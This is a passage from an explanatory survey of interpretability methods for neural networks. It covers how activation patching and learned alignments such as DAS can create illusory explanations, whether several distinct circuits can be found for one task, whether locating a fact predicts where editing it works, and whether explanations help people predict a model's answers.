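This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible functions to match language models to an algorithm that works out who received something in a sentence about two people. The match reached 100% accuracy with models that still had random weights and could not do the task.

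One reply is that the theorem proves a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new kinds of input. This is a good reason to require the fifth test, though the random models passed on held-out sentences of the same type. Another reply is to allow only linear functions. This assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some of it is not stored that way.

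A third reply is that the explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that allows this. This is reasonable if the explanations differ only in which neurons they name. But the "same colour" and "left of" explanations predict different answers once the table is brown, so the second test can distinguish them.

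Circuits that look different sometimes perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a text, using five language models and words of varying rarity. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the connections found only with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, the alternative circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit on the other's inputs before deciding whether they have found one mechanism or two.

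Yavuz also found alternatives within a single group of neurons. Three small language models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. The groups had similar effects when the question was reworded but much weaker effects on other questions, so they would do poorly on the fifth test.

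### Patches that open a dormant path

A patch can also produce exactly the predicted answer through a path that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction $v$ of a hidden state:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \bigl(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\bigr)\,v$$

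A hypothetical hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for a white table and 1 for a brown one, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second pushes the answer towards "no", but it is 0 for every ordinary photograph. The base photograph, with the white table, therefore gives (−1, 0), and the source photograph, with the brown table, gives (1, 0).

Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ by $\sqrt{2}$ in this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) and the result is (0, 1). The second coordinate has risen, so the network answers "no", as the same-colour rule predicts, even though the network never uses colour. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the colour coordinate into a change in the second coordinate, which does affect the answer.

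Copying the whole state from the source gives (1, 0), which leaves the answer at "yes". Copying only part of the state therefore has an effect that copying all of it does not. This is a useful warning sign but not proof, because a network could have two real mechanisms that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider that possible but unlikely to be common.

They found such a direction in GPT-2, in a feedforward layer that earlier work had found to be almost irrelevant to the task. They also used DAS to find a direction in another part of the network, which passed further checks on its role in the computation. DAS can therefore succeed, but its score alone is not enough to tell when it has failed.

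In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which they had helped to develop. They mainly objected that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero and checks whether the effect remains. Wu and colleagues applied it to a toy network that copies its input through a single hidden unit. Patching that unit is clearly the right explanation, but 80% of the effect disappeared, so the test would class it as an illusion. They also noted that the patches in GPT-2's feedforward layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, and that Makelov and colleagues had relied on shifts in the logits instead.

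The first objection is a convincing criticism of the definition, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses the direction in question. Later work has made the general worry more serious. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parasite Features* that the problem can arise without an unused coordinate. It can arise whenever one direction separates the inputs, an unrelated one steers the output, and the inputs form tight enough clusters, because a linear function can then join the two directions.

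To demonstrate this, they chose a rule that no competent model follows: a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "the woman are". A function only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the language model Pythia-1b appear to follow it. They also tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, replacing the carry with that of a sum that has none should change the answer to 81, and their learned function could produce such changes in Llama-3.1-8B. But removing the two dimensions identified with this function lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have compensated, but it could evidently add without those dimensions.

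Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made comparison with the whole state a standard check. They proved that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to approximately the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer in the opposite direction. In the example above, patching along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, lowers the second coordinate by 1 and cancels the effect of the first patch.

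Published DAS scores often exceed the effect of a full replacement. On film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects. The position-ID experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because Assouel and colleagues calculated their key swap from averages instead of training it to change the answer.

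### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have often taken a successful edit as evidence that they edited the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter text model, could state correctly. For each fact, they used activation patching to estimate how much of the information each layer held. They then changed the fact by editing the weights of one feedforward layer at a time.

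The location where patching had found a fact was a poor guide to where edits would work. The correlation between patching results and edit success was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative, −0.13, in the layer people usually edited. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. These figures need some caution because the edits succeeded almost completely in every layer but the last, which left little variation to explain. However, Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, measures and models.

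Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. An edit can therefore also work by opening a dormant path, whether or not the fact was located there. The results do not prove that patching had located the facts wrongly, because where information normally passes is a separate question from where someone can override it.

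Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the same point using truthfulness as the example. Earlier work had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as important for truthful answers, and a simple edit worked much better there than at random heads. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 identified earlier, and both sets came close to the results of retraining the output weights of every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own.

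Knowing what a layer does can guide editing better than knowing that it affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared layers chosen for their effect on the output with layers that play a particular role in recalling a fact. For facts about athletes, the second group were the layers where a simple classifier could suddenly read the athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors. Edits to these layers held up better when the researchers rephrased the question as multiple choice or retrained the model on some of the old facts. Edits to layers chosen for their effect on the output were often no better than edits to the whole model.

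Averages over many facts can also hide differences between individual cases. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that patching and editing both identified the early and middle feedforward layers at the last word of the subject. The best layers for each only partly overlapped, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing edits. Even for a single fact, the layer can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 of a language model, depending on how the prompt introduced the tower.

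### Whether people can predict the model

An explanation should also help people understand the model. One test is whether they predict its behavior better with the explanation than without it. In *Do Explanations Make VQA Models More Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess what a model would answer to a question about a picture, or whether it would be right. Heat maps did not make people better at either task, but they did improve when they saw the model's real answer after each guess.

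*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger test with 1,150 participants. People studied a classifier's decisions together with heat maps, then predicted its decisions on new images. The maps helped people notice that a classifier was using the background to tell huskies from wolves, a fault that the location of the evidence reveals. They did not help people understand a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs.

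Concept-based explanations add some information about what the model detected. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) shows people sets of similar image fragments, with each set representing a concept the classifier uses, and marks where each concept appears. This improved people's predictions in two of the same three kinds of task.

These experiments tested image classifiers and an early question-answering model rather than current vision-language models. Predicting a model's answers well also doesn't guarantee understanding, since the people who improved by seeing the model's answers had learned its habits without any account of how it worked. For the kitchen question, a fairer test would be to show people an explanation and then ask them to predict the model's answer when the table and the chair are swapped.
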